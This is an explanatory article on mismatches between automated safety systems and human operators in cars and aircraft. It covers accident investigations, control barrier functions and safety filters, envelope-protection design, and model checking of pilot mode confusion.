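# Human-automation mismatch and the limits of automated safety control in vehicles and aircraft

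## What the automation knows and what the operator believes

Many cars and aircraft have automatic systems that intervene when their sensors indicate danger. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a collision looks imminent and the driver has braked too weakly or not at all. Envelope protection, part of the flight-control software of many airliners, stops or discourages commands that would take the aircraft past set aerodynamic or structural limits. Other systems, such as autopilots and the lane-centring functions of newer cars, steer for long stretches while the operator (the pilot or driver) supervises. Most of these systems respond to the state of the vehicle and its surroundings but do not estimate what the operator believes is happening, so the system and the operator can act on different information about the same situation.

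This happened to an Iberia Airbus A320 landing at Bilbao on the night of 7 February 2001 with 143 people on board. The crew had disconnected the autopilot at 400 feet and were flying by hand through gusts. FlightGlobal reported that a downdraft caught the aircraft at about 50 feet. It was sinking at around 1,200 feet a minute, a sink-rate warning sounded twice, and both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks to raise the nose before touchdown. According to CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the report of Spain's accident investigation commission, the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection had activated and prevented the nose from rising. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and above a critical value the wing stalls. The software was limiting this angle to prevent a stall, even though the pilots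 needed to raise the nose to avoid hitting the runway. The aircraft struck the runway slightly nose-down and its nose gear collapsed. One passenger was seriously injured, and the aircraft was damaged beyond economic repair.

The investigators traced the event to a combination of gusts, windshear and simultaneous stick movements by both pilots that the designers had not accounted for. The summary *IB 1456 hard landing, A320, Bilbao airport, Spain, February 2001* records that Airbus then removed a "rate" term from the conditions that trigger the protection. This changed how the software used its flight data but gave it no new information about the pilots. The general question is whether such remedies are sufficient. When can a system act safely on sensor evidence alone, how does it fail in situations its designers left out, and what happens when the operator and the automation disagree about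 what is going on?

### One vehicle, two controllers

An automatic controller works in a loop. Sensors measure speed, height or the distance to the car ahead, and a computer combines the measurements into an estimate of the vehicle's state. A decision rule turns the estimate into a command, and actuators apply it to the brakes, steering or control surfaces. The vehicle responds, and the sensors measure again.

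The operator forms a second control loop around the same vehicle, using eyes, judgement and hands. In the A320, both loops pass through the software, and no cable joins the sidestick to the elevators. According to CIAIAC, the computers receive the flight data and sidestick positions, and programmed laws determine how far the control surfaces should move. The two sidesticks move independently, so neither pilot can feel the other's inputs, although a voice announces "dual input" when both sticks are in use. The software adds the two inputs together.

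Let *x̂* be the computer's estimate of the state, *h* the operator's input, and *m* what the operator believes the automation is doing. The actuators receive the command *u* = *g*(*x̂*, *h*), where *g* is the decision rule. The operator's input is *h* = *p*(*s*, *m*), where *s* is what the operator sees and feels. A system is operator-blind when *g* contains no estimate of *m*. When *m* is wrong, the operator will supply inputs that make sense given *m* but may be useless or harmful under *g*, and an operator-blind system treats them the same as informed inputs.

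### Input, attention and belief

Designers can give a system three kinds of data about its operator. Input is the movement of a stick, pedal or wheel, and nearly every system has it. AEB, for example, needs the brake pedal's position to determine whether the driver has responded. Attention is where the operator is looking and whether they are following the task, which a driver monitoring system estimates with a camera or a steering sensor. Belief is what the operator thinks is happening and expects the automation to do about it. No sensor measures belief directly, so a system or an investigator has to infer it from input and attention.

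A crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 shows how much the automation's information can differ from the operator's beliefs. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's system for steering and speed control. The car hit a Honda that was stationary in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. Recorded data showed that neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision. The monitoring system issued attention alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, but rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence, throughout the last five seconds, when he glanced at the windscreen for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The system classified a driver as distracted only after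 five unbroken seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

There is much less evidence of what the driver believed. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but no instrument recorded what he expected the car to do about a stopped vehicle. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, and the owner's manual did not state this. NTSB concluded that he relied too much on the automation, which is a reasonable inference from where he looked, but still an inference. A better camera would have caught the glances but not shown what he believed, since a driver can look straight at a stopped car and still expect the automation to brake.

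### Modes, surprises and limits

BlueCruise also illustrates most of the basic vocabulary. Modes are states of the automation in which the same input or event has different effects. In hands-free mode the driver may take both hands off the wheel, but in hands-required mode a series of warnings begins after 15 seconds without steering input. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the system automatically switches from hands-free to hands-required mode. The driver's mental model is his or her understanding of what the car is doing and what it will do next. A driver who has passed 80 mph and keeps both hands off the wheel, thinking hands-free mode is still on, is in mode confusion. The automation surprise comes when the warning appears and the driver notices that the car is not doing what he or she expected. The mismatch can be short and harmless. On the San Antonio trip, the display twice showed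 a prompt to put hands on the wheel as BlueCruise left hands-free mode, and both times the driver complied within two seconds.

Professional pilots face harder cases. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working autoflight system did something unexpected. In one scenario, an aircraft is climbing to an altitude the pilot has selected. As the system begins to capture that altitude, air traffic control assigns a lower one. The pilot enters it, but the aircraft keeps climbing because the system does not respond to the new setting in capture mode. Manual flying has no equivalent. Of the 89 pilots who received this scenario, 49% gave only sound explanations and 42% gave no sound ones. Across all five scenarios, the share giving only sound explanations ranged from 21% to 83%, and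 flight experience made no measurable difference.

A system's design limits are the conditions engineers designed and tested it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature meant for traffic jams on freeways. Ford's 65 mph threshold is also a design limit. The company chose it to avoid false activation, which is a protective action taken when there is no hazard, such as braking for an overpass. The fallback, which in the Mach-E was the driver, is the person or system that must keep the vehicle safe when the automation cannot.

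An override is an operator input that the automation is designed to follow instead of its own plan. Overrides vary widely in scope. The overview *Level of Driving Automation* says a partially automated car should disengage "immediately upon driver request". The override button on an A320 sidestick cancels the other pilot's input but leaves the envelope protection in place. When false angle-of-attack readings caused this protection to push down the nose of an A321 near Pamplona in 2014, the crew could fly level only by holding the stick two-thirds of the way back. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* recounts that they removed the protection by switching off a unit that supplied it with air data.

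For cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six standard levels that divide responsibility between driver and system. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 a system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2, partial driving automation, it handles both while the driver watches the road and remains the fallback. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task within its design limits but may ask a person to take over. Under SAE International (2016), it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Level 4 systems provide their own fallback within their design limits, and Level 5 systems do so without such limits. The 2021 revision aimed to clarify the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, which had caused trouble, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*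 (2021). AEB falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment.

The levels describe roles as the designers intended them. A driver who neglects the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver under the standard. This helps assign responsibility, but it doesn't establish whether the person in the seat understands the role or can realistically fill it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that operators may have a poor chance of taking over successfully. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include handling the worst moments.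 When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the process, so the job calls for more skill than average.

Meanwhile, the operator's manual skill fades. It depends on fine timing, which deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one when taking over. Knowledge of the process also fades, as does the operator's sense of its current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

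Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can also hide the fault until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

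Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by laboratory and plant studies of its time, and it contains no accident rates. Its argument could hold even if automation prevents far more harm than it causes. It also applies unevenly to cars, because a driver gets no simulator sessions and may have two seconds to respond rather than several minutes. Bainbridge thought that failures unfolding within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, and AEB exists for roughly that situation. Still, the core of the argument has lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, revisited it with case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persist.

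### Three answers, and the evidence for them

One answer is that sensor evidence of the physical state is enough, because a controller that can compute which states still allow escape from the hazard can intervene at the boundary of those states, whatever the operator believes. For a similar reason, Bainbridge favoured checking the effects of actions, which requires no assumptions about the operator's strategy.

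The automation also needs information about its operator, because the same turn of the wheel can be a deliberate swerve or a lapse, and sensors pointed at the road may not be enough to tell which. Bainbridge's paper describes an early version of this idea, the engineer William Rouse's proposal that a computer monitor eye movements to check that the operator is scanning the right instruments.

The third answer is to make the machine simple enough for the operator to understand it correctly. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge wanted the computer to use methods and a pace the person could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

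These answers conflict in places. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can simplify the automation very much, because the airspace it must handle is complex, and they put their hopes in better training. If they are right, the third answer has to take a weaker form, working only through displays and training. The second answer has the same problem as in San Antonio, because cameras track the operator's attention, while the argument for knowing the operator often depends on knowing what the operator believes. The first answer depends heavily on whether the designers' list of situations was complete, and at Bilbao it was not.

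Several kinds of evidence bear on these points. Proofs from control theory and formal models apply to every case that meets their assumptions, but only to those cases, so their value for a real car depends on whether the assumed sensor errors and braking distances hold. Experiments can establish causes by changing one factor at a time, but participants in a simulator face no danger and often expect something to happen. Surveys reach pilots with thousands of hours in real cockpits, but the pilots have time to think over their explanations. Accident investigations can reconstruct a few seconds in great detail, including what each controller did, but they cannot show how often the same system succeeds because they examine cases where something has failed. Trials of operator monitoring can show whether a camera detects a lapse and whether a warning shortens it.

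Fleet records allow crashes to be compared across large numbers of vehicles with and without a system, so they are the best evidence on whether it does more good than harm overall. However, an average does not show the individual cases in which the system caused harm. The records also depend on crashes being reported, and the NTSB considers the US regulator's data on crashes with partial automation likely to be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks after it happened, when its staff came across the driver's post on an online forum.

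## Control theory: keeping a vehicle safe without knowing the operator

Whether a car can stop before it hits an obstacle depends on the distance between them, the car's speed and the grip of its tyres. The driver's beliefs don't change any of these, which is the strongest reason to think that sensor evidence is enough. A designer can therefore assume that the driver may do anything the controls physically allow, and check whether the automation could still prevent a crash.

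Control theorists can treat the driver's input as a bounded disturbance, which is unknown at any moment but stays within known limits, like the gusts an aircraft must withstand. A driver can misunderstand a car in more ways than anyone could list, but those misunderstandings can affect the car only through the steering wheel and pedals, which have a limited range of movement. If the automation can keep the car safe against every input in that range, it can do so whatever false beliefs the driver holds.

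### The safe set

A crash can become unavoidable well before it happens. A car travelling at 72 mph towards a wall 20 metres away cannot brake in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no limit now may make a later failure unavoidable. Designers therefore define the failure states, such as contact with another vehicle, and work backwards to find every state from which failure is inevitable. The remaining states form the safe set, and from each of them at least one course of action avoids failure indefinitely.

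Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, define the set through a value function *V*. Let *l*(*x*) be the margin to failure in state *x*, which is negative once the vehicle has failed. Then

*V*(*x*) = min{ *l*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*x*′) }

where *x*′ is the state that follows when the actuators apply the command *u*. *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the vehicle will ever have if the controller always chooses the best command from now on. The safe set contains every state in which *V*(*x*) is zero or more.

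This formula gives the automation full control, which is realistic on an A320 because its software can discard a sidestick command. In most cars, however, the steering wheel is mechanically linked to the road wheels, and AEB must cope with whatever the driver does with it. For an operator input *h* that the automation cannot block, the designer replaces "max over *u*" with "max over *u* of the min over *h*", so the automation chooses the command that works best against the worst the operator could do. This calculation does not include the operator's belief *m*. *Human-AI Safety* identifies this mathematics, robust dynamic game theory, as the core framework for the safety of human-automation systems.

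The size of the calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, needed six variables to describe a car avoiding an obstacle, which made an exact solution impractical. They instead trained a neural network to approximate the boundary, using more than 300 avoidance runs by four drivers, artificially expanded to 31 million samples. A boundary learned this way is an estimate, so the reliability of any guarantee based on it is limited by the quality of the data.

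### The barrier condition

A safety filter is software that modifies the operator's command if it would take the vehicle out of the safe set, and otherwise passes it on unchanged. The simplest filter does nothing until the vehicle reaches the edge of the set, then takes over completely. A barrier function lets the filter act earlier and more gently.

Let *b*(*x*) be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the basic result to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. The vehicle never leaves the set if *b* is not falling at the edge, that is, if d*b*/d*t* ≥ 0 wherever *b* = 0. The modern condition extends this to the whole set:

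d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*α*·*b*

where *α* is a positive constant. Deep inside the set the margin may shrink quickly, but it may shrink only slowly near the edge and not at all on it. The filter then selects the command *u* that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the operator's input *h*. This is a complete decision rule *g*(*x̂*, *h*) in the sense of the previous section, and it is operator-blind.

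Ames and colleagues show that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the vehicle in the set. For closed and bounded sets the reverse also holds, so the condition is no stricter than safety requires. If noise or a modelling error pushes the vehicle slightly outside the set, the same rule drives it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems whose real dynamics deviate from the model.

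### Stopping for a stationary obstacle

Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and can brake at 7 m/s². It takes 0.3 seconds for the brakes to act after the system decides to use them, and the speed stays constant during this delay. These are round figures for illustration. The distance the car needs is

*d* = *v*²/(2·7) + 0.3*v*

At 72 mph (32.2 m/s), this gives 74 metres of braking and 10 metres travelled during the delay, or about 84 metres in total. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), it gives 29 metres of braking and 6 metres during the delay, or about 35 metres. The higher speed is 1.6 times the lower one but requires 2.4 times the distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

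The driver may be asleep, may expect the cruise control to handle the obstacle, or may have seen it and be about to brake. A system that begins to brake at 84 metres stops the car in time in all three cases.

Ames and colleagues give a general method for turning an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, into a barrier function. The function assigns to each state the smallest margin the vehicle would reach if the manoeuvre began there. For hard braking this is *b* = *D* − *d*, where *D* is the distance to the obstacle. If the delay is ignored, the barrier condition requires a deceleration of at least 7·(1 − *αb*/*v*) m/s². With *α* at 1 per second, a car at 72 mph would start to brake gently when *b* falls to 32 metres, or about 106 metres from the obstacle, and would need its full braking power only if *b* reached zero. With *α* at 4 per second, braking starts just 8 metres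 before the last point at which the car could still stop in time. The proof holds for either setting, so designers can choose how abrupt the intervention feels.

The example also shows a drawback of ignoring the driver's intentions. A driver who plans to change into an empty lane 60 metres before the obstacle is in no danger, but a filter that can only brake will count the car as outside the safe set and slow it anyway. The designer could delay the braking to spare such drivers, but this would give up the guarantee for drivers who had no plan to change lanes. A forward sensor can't distinguish the two until one of them turns the wheel.

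### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The Simplex arrangement applies similar reasoning to software that is too complex to verify. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its traditional form, in which two controllers can run the same machine. The advanced controller does the normal work and may use machine learning or other unverified methods. The baseline controller is simpler. Engineers certify it in advance, along with a decision module that switches between the two controllers. The module must switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module can also switch back once the system is safe and stable. The safety guarantee holds even if the advanced controller has bugs, because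 it depends only on the two certified parts. Auto GCAS, the F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system, follows this pattern, with a fixed roll and pull-up as its trusted manoeuvre.

Certifying the baseline controller in advance can be difficult. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced this step with checks that run during operation. They proved their version safe and applied it to groups of F-16s under neural-network control. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

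For this kind of argument, it makes little difference whether the untrusted commands come from software or a person. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that allow both "potentially unsafe" learned controllers and humans to operate safety-critical systems. The operator will notice how often the filter intervenes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods built around a backup manoeuvre by the states in which each leaves the incoming command unchanged. If two filters are equally safe, the one with more such states will interrupt the operator less.

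### Tests with people at the controls

Recent experiments suggest that safety filters can work with real drivers even without a model of the driver. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on a full-size car while a driver drifted it around a closed course. Ordinary electronic stability control confines a car to a small region in which it is stable without correction. This filter allowed a larger region, an ellipse of sideslip angles and turning rates from which the car could still recover, and kept the car inside it during extreme manoeuvres. A better physical model can therefore reduce interference with a skilled driver, although a closed course has none of the obstacles and traffic that make a driver's intentions hard to infer.

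Oh and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 83 people drove in a racing simulator. Of these, 29 had a last-resort filter, which took full control at the edge of the safe set. Another 29 had a smooth filter, which made the smallest change that satisfied a barrier condition, and the other 25 had no help. Both filters used the same learned value function, and neither explicitly modeled the driver's intentions. The smooth filter intervened for more of the session than the last-resort filter (30.3% against 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's commands was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers with the smooth filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and reported feeling more in control than those with the last-resort filter.

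The researchers link abrupt overrides to automation surprise, and their results suggest that designers can soften the experience without estimating what the driver believes. The study did not establish that drivers understood the filter better, and the difference in collisions was not significant. Its participants were unpaid volunteers from one university community, and the simulator did not move. Oh and colleagues did not train the filter against a worst-case opponent, because a rival who might swerve into the car at any moment would make overtaking impossible, a problem for any system that shares a road with other people. They acknowledge that this choice rules out an absolute guarantee against collisions.

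Combining two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If a person steers left around an obstacle and the automation steers right, the average of the two goes straight into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies its filter to the combined command. In a virtual-reality study of remote robot control, participants reported more trust and less interference with the filtered assistance than when they controlled the robot alone.

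Zhao and colleagues added a model of the driver, but only to reduce conflict. The boundary at which a collision becomes unavoidable depends on the car and the obstacle. They calculate an "insight" score between 0 and 1 by comparing the driver's action with the best one available, and use it to decide how much authority the driver should keep near that boundary. Because they infer awareness from the driver's input, they cannot distinguish a driver who has not seen the obstacle from one who has seen it and reacted badly, although a warning might help the first but not the second.

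### What the guarantee depends on

The proofs are valid only for vehicles that meet their assumptions, and the stopping example shows how much depends on each.

The filter needs accurate sensor readings because it computes *b* from the estimate *x̂* rather than the real state. If the sensor overstates the distance by 10 metres, the car at 72 mph brakes 10 metres too late and hits the obstacle at about 26 mph. A designer can allow for an error of known size by making the car brake earlier, but this doesn't help when the software rules out a real obstacle, as Ford's cruise control did with stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

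A false sensor reading can also make the protection dangerous. This happened to the A321 near Pamplona, and to the Boeing 737 MAX when its MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Treating the operator as a disturbance makes such a fault worse. If the crew keeps pulling against the automation, that may be the best available evidence that a sensor has failed, but the filter is designed to cancel that input.

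The system also needs an accurate value for braking power. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 139 metres to stop from 72 mph. A system that assumes 7 m/s² and starts braking 84 metres away will hit the obstacle at about 47 mph. Always assuming the worst road would prevent this, but on a dry day the car would brake about 55 metres earlier than necessary. The system also needs a value for delay, which is harder to get when the driver is remote. *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering* (2025) proposes an onboard filter that predicts the transmission delay and corrects for differences between commanded and actual acceleration.

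The operator must also be unable to defeat the recovery. Suppose pressing the accelerator cancels the automatic braking. The worst-case input *h* then includes a driver who keeps the accelerator pressed all the way to the obstacle, and under the "max over *u* of the min over *h*" rule almost no state with an obstacle ahead remains safe. The designer can remove the override, but then the driver cannot cancel a false activation. If the override stays, the safety argument has to include a claim about when drivers will use it, and therefore about what they believe.

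### When the fallback is a person

The most important assumption is that the fallback does not rely on the operator. Suppose the system only warns the driver at 84 metres and leaves the braking to them. A driver who takes 2 seconds to brake hits the obstacle at about 62 mph, and one who takes 2.6 seconds reaches it before the brakes come on. The 0.3-second delay in the formula was a property of the machinery, which engineers can measure and put a limit on. A human delay depends on *m* and has no upper limit, because a driver who expects the car to brake may wait for it to do so.

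*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026), a theoretical paper on flight control, shows the same dependence in a formal proof. The aircraft in its model responds to the sum of the pilot's command and the automation's. A filter adjusts only the automation's share and may always set it to zero, so it always has a permitted option and the pilot always keeps authority. However, setting the automation's share to zero is safe only if the pilot alone would keep the aircraft within its limits. The paper's definition of a barrier function *b* includes this requirement: the condition d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*α*·*b* must already hold when the automation contributes nothing.

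Uzun and Yildiz's proof relies on a model of the pilot. The modeled pilot responds to the gap between the desired and actual pitch of the aircraft, with a gain, a constant for anticipation and a constant for the lag of nerves and muscles. Uzun and Yildiz also assume that the pilot and aircraft together are stable, on the grounds that the pilot is well trained. These are reasonable choices for a tracking task, but the model has no variable for what the pilot thinks the automation is doing. A pilot who believes that the autopilot is already correcting the pitch may not respond to the gap at all, in which case the proof, though still correct, would not apply to the aircraft.

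Uzun and Yildiz's main result is also relevant to systems that adapt to the operator. They define workload as the square of the pilot's output plus the square of its rate of change. Faulty automation disturbs the flight, which changes the pilot's workload, so a system that uses workload to decide how much help to give may continue to allow the faulty help. They avoid this feedback loop by calculating how the flight would have gone with the pilot alone and keeping the actual flight close to that. With this method, the workload limits no longer drifted in simulations of an F-16 with four kinds of severely faulty assistance. The pilot was also simulated, so the experiments test the mathematics but not whether real pilots behave like the model.

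In partial driving automation, the driver is by definition the fallback, so a proof about the car alone cannot show that the system is safe. Such a proof is enough for an automatic brake that acts by itself, provided that the other assumptions hold.

### Does a good controller need a model of its operator?

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a well-known theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the driver is part of the system, the theorem seems to imply that a good controller needs a model of the driver, which would rule out control that works without knowing the operator.

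The good regulator theorem applies only to regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states formally that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, any that is maximally simple must be a homomorphic image of the regulated system, roughly a coarse-grained copy. More complicated regulators may perform equally well without being copies. The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which no car has. Predictability is also the wrong goal for automatic emergency braking (AEB), because any outcome without a collision is acceptable, however unpredictable.

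Virgo and colleagues proved a version that holds for every good regulator. They call a regulator good if there is a set of desirable states, covering both the regulator and its surroundings, that the pair never leaves once inside, which is close to the safe set described above. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently, but the beliefs may be trivial. In their example, a doorstop has no internal state that could change, so its only "belief" is that the door is in one of the positions where a doorstop works. By the same reasoning, an automatic brake could satisfy the theorem with one fixed belief about its driver, that the driver may do anything the controls allow, which is the same bounded disturbance as before.

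Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's internal model principle of 1976 is more precise but concerns a different task. In its standard form, the principle requires a controller to contain a copy of the process that generates a persistent disturbance if it must cancel that disturbance completely, even when the vehicle's parameters are slightly off. A cruise control can hold exactly 60 mph on a steady slope because it keeps a running sum of past speed errors, which acts as a model of a constant disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out the additional conditions for building such controllers for nonlinear systems. A safety filter has an easier task because it only has to keep *b* from falling below zero, and a limit on the size of the disturbance may be enough for that. A driver's inputs also don't come from a fixed equation that a designer could copy.

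Neither result shows whether a safety system must represent its operator's beliefs. That depends on whether the automation can complete the recovery alone.

### Limits the pilot can and cannot exceed

Aircraft manufacturers have had to decide how far to treat the pilot as a disturbance. The Airbus A320, the first airliner with full envelope protection, has hard limits. In normal operation, its software discards any part of a sidestick command that would exceed them, and the crew can get past them only by changing the software's control law. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying unusual force to the controls.

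The argument for hard limits is that they let the pilot react fully and at once. Very few airline pilots have flown at 2.5 g, the A320's structural design limit, so without protection a pilot avoiding a collision would have to approach that limit cautiously and lose time. Protection lets the pilot move the stick as far as it goes. When an A320 lost both engines and came down on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain could hold the stick fully back without risking a stall.

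Supporters of soft limits point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive off San Francisco in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, and damaged the tail. A hard limit would have prevented them from pulling that hard. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protection would have kept it level. Both arguments are about what a different aircraft would have done in a single case, so they provide little evidence about which design saves more lives.

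In control-theory terms, a hard limit meets the requirement that the operator cannot defeat the recovery. Its safety therefore depends on the sensors and on whether the designers thought of every hazard, and they had not done so at Bilbao. A soft limit lets the pilot correct such errors and treats force on the controls as a sign that the pilot means to override it. But a startled pilot with a false picture of the situation may pull just as hard as one who has correctly recognised a faulty sensor.

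Soft limits therefore help only if pilots are good at telling a wrong limit from a right one. Suppose the protection is right in 99 of every 100 activations, and pilots override it every time it is wrong but also in 2% of the cases where it is right. They would make about two wrong overrides for every correct one. If the protection were wrong in 10 of every 100 activations, the same pilots would make more than five correct overrides for every wrong one. Whether pilots should be able to override the protection depends on how reliable the sensors are and how well pilots understand what the software is doing, and neither can be determined from a proof about the aircraft.

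## Formal models of an operator who misreads the machine

Before anyone has flown an aircraft, an engineer can look for ways pilots might misunderstand its software. The engineer models the software as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and models what a pilot plausibly believes about it as a smaller system of the same kind. A program then runs the two models together through every possible sequence of events and looks for a state in which they differ in a way that matters.

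This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking, and engineers also use it on computer hardware and communication protocols. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies it to an incident from a NASA simulator study.

### A climb that did not stop

In the NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew, level at 2,100 feet, received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he changed to a mode that holds a set airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level the aircraft off, and a tenth of a second after that he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed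 through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs: at a set vertical speed (VERT SPD), at a set airspeed (IAS), along a levelling-off curve (ALT CAP) or not at all (ALT HLD). A separate setting, altitude capture, determines whether the climb stops at the selected altitude, here 5,000 feet. When capture is armed and the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to ALT CAP and disarms capture. If the pilot then selects VERT SPD or IAS, the autopilot no longer stops the climb at 5,000 feet. Before the switch, the same action would only have changed how fast the aircraft got there.

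Rushby reduced this to three variables. The first, *p*, is the autopilot's pitch mode, and the second, *c*, is true when the capture is armed. The third, *k*, describes the pilot's mental model and is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. The mental model is simple and reasonable, but it doesn't include ALT CAP. In it, the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it.

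| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD | *p* becomes that mode | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | *c* switches between true and false | *k* switches between true and false |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | If *c* is true, *p* becomes ALT CAP and *c* becomes false | None |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If *c* is true or *p* is ALT CAP, *p* becomes ALT HLD and *c* becomes false | *k* becomes false |

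The two machines agree when the pilot expects the aircraft to level off in exactly those states in which the autopilot is set to do it:

*k* = (*c* or *p* = ALT CAP)

The program applies the rules in every order and checks this condition after each one. It found a violation after three events.

| Event | *p* | *c* | *k* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | false | false | Yes |
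| Pilot arms the capture | VERT SPD | true | true | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | false | true | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | false | true | No |

This is the sequence from the simulator, and the search took 0.24 seconds. The model contains no heights or speeds, and it allows physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude without first getting near it. These extra sequences may produce false alarms but can't make the program miss a real error, because it still checks every sequence that can happen.

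Rushby did not know whether these rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he chose the mental model already knowing about the incident. Rediscovering a known surprise is therefore weak evidence that the method would have predicted it. His attempts to repair the design are better evidence, because they exposed a problem that an earlier manual analysis had not reported.

### Repairs that create new surprises

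Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had done that earlier analysis, proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft has reached the selected altitude and the autopilot has changed to ALT HLD. When Rushby put this change into the model, the program found a new mismatch. A pilot who armed the capture and then selected ALT HLD, perhaps to stay level for a while, would cancel the capture without expecting to.

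In Rushby's next version, ALT HLD suspended the capture instead of cancelling it. The program then found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would expect to have cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would keep levelling off. Rushby finally made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP, and the program found no errors in the seven states that could still occur.

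The last repair depends on a questionable assumption. In Rushby's code, the condition that blocks the button also blocks the change to *k*, as if the pilot knew the press did nothing. A pilot who has never heard of ALT CAP has no reason to know that. If pressing the button changes *k* but not *c*, the mismatch returns.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that reverses *k* at arbitrary moments, which produced many errors. He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With both changes, the pilot's expectation was correct after every action the pilot took. The result depends on pilots looking at the light each time.

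### Whether the display shows enough

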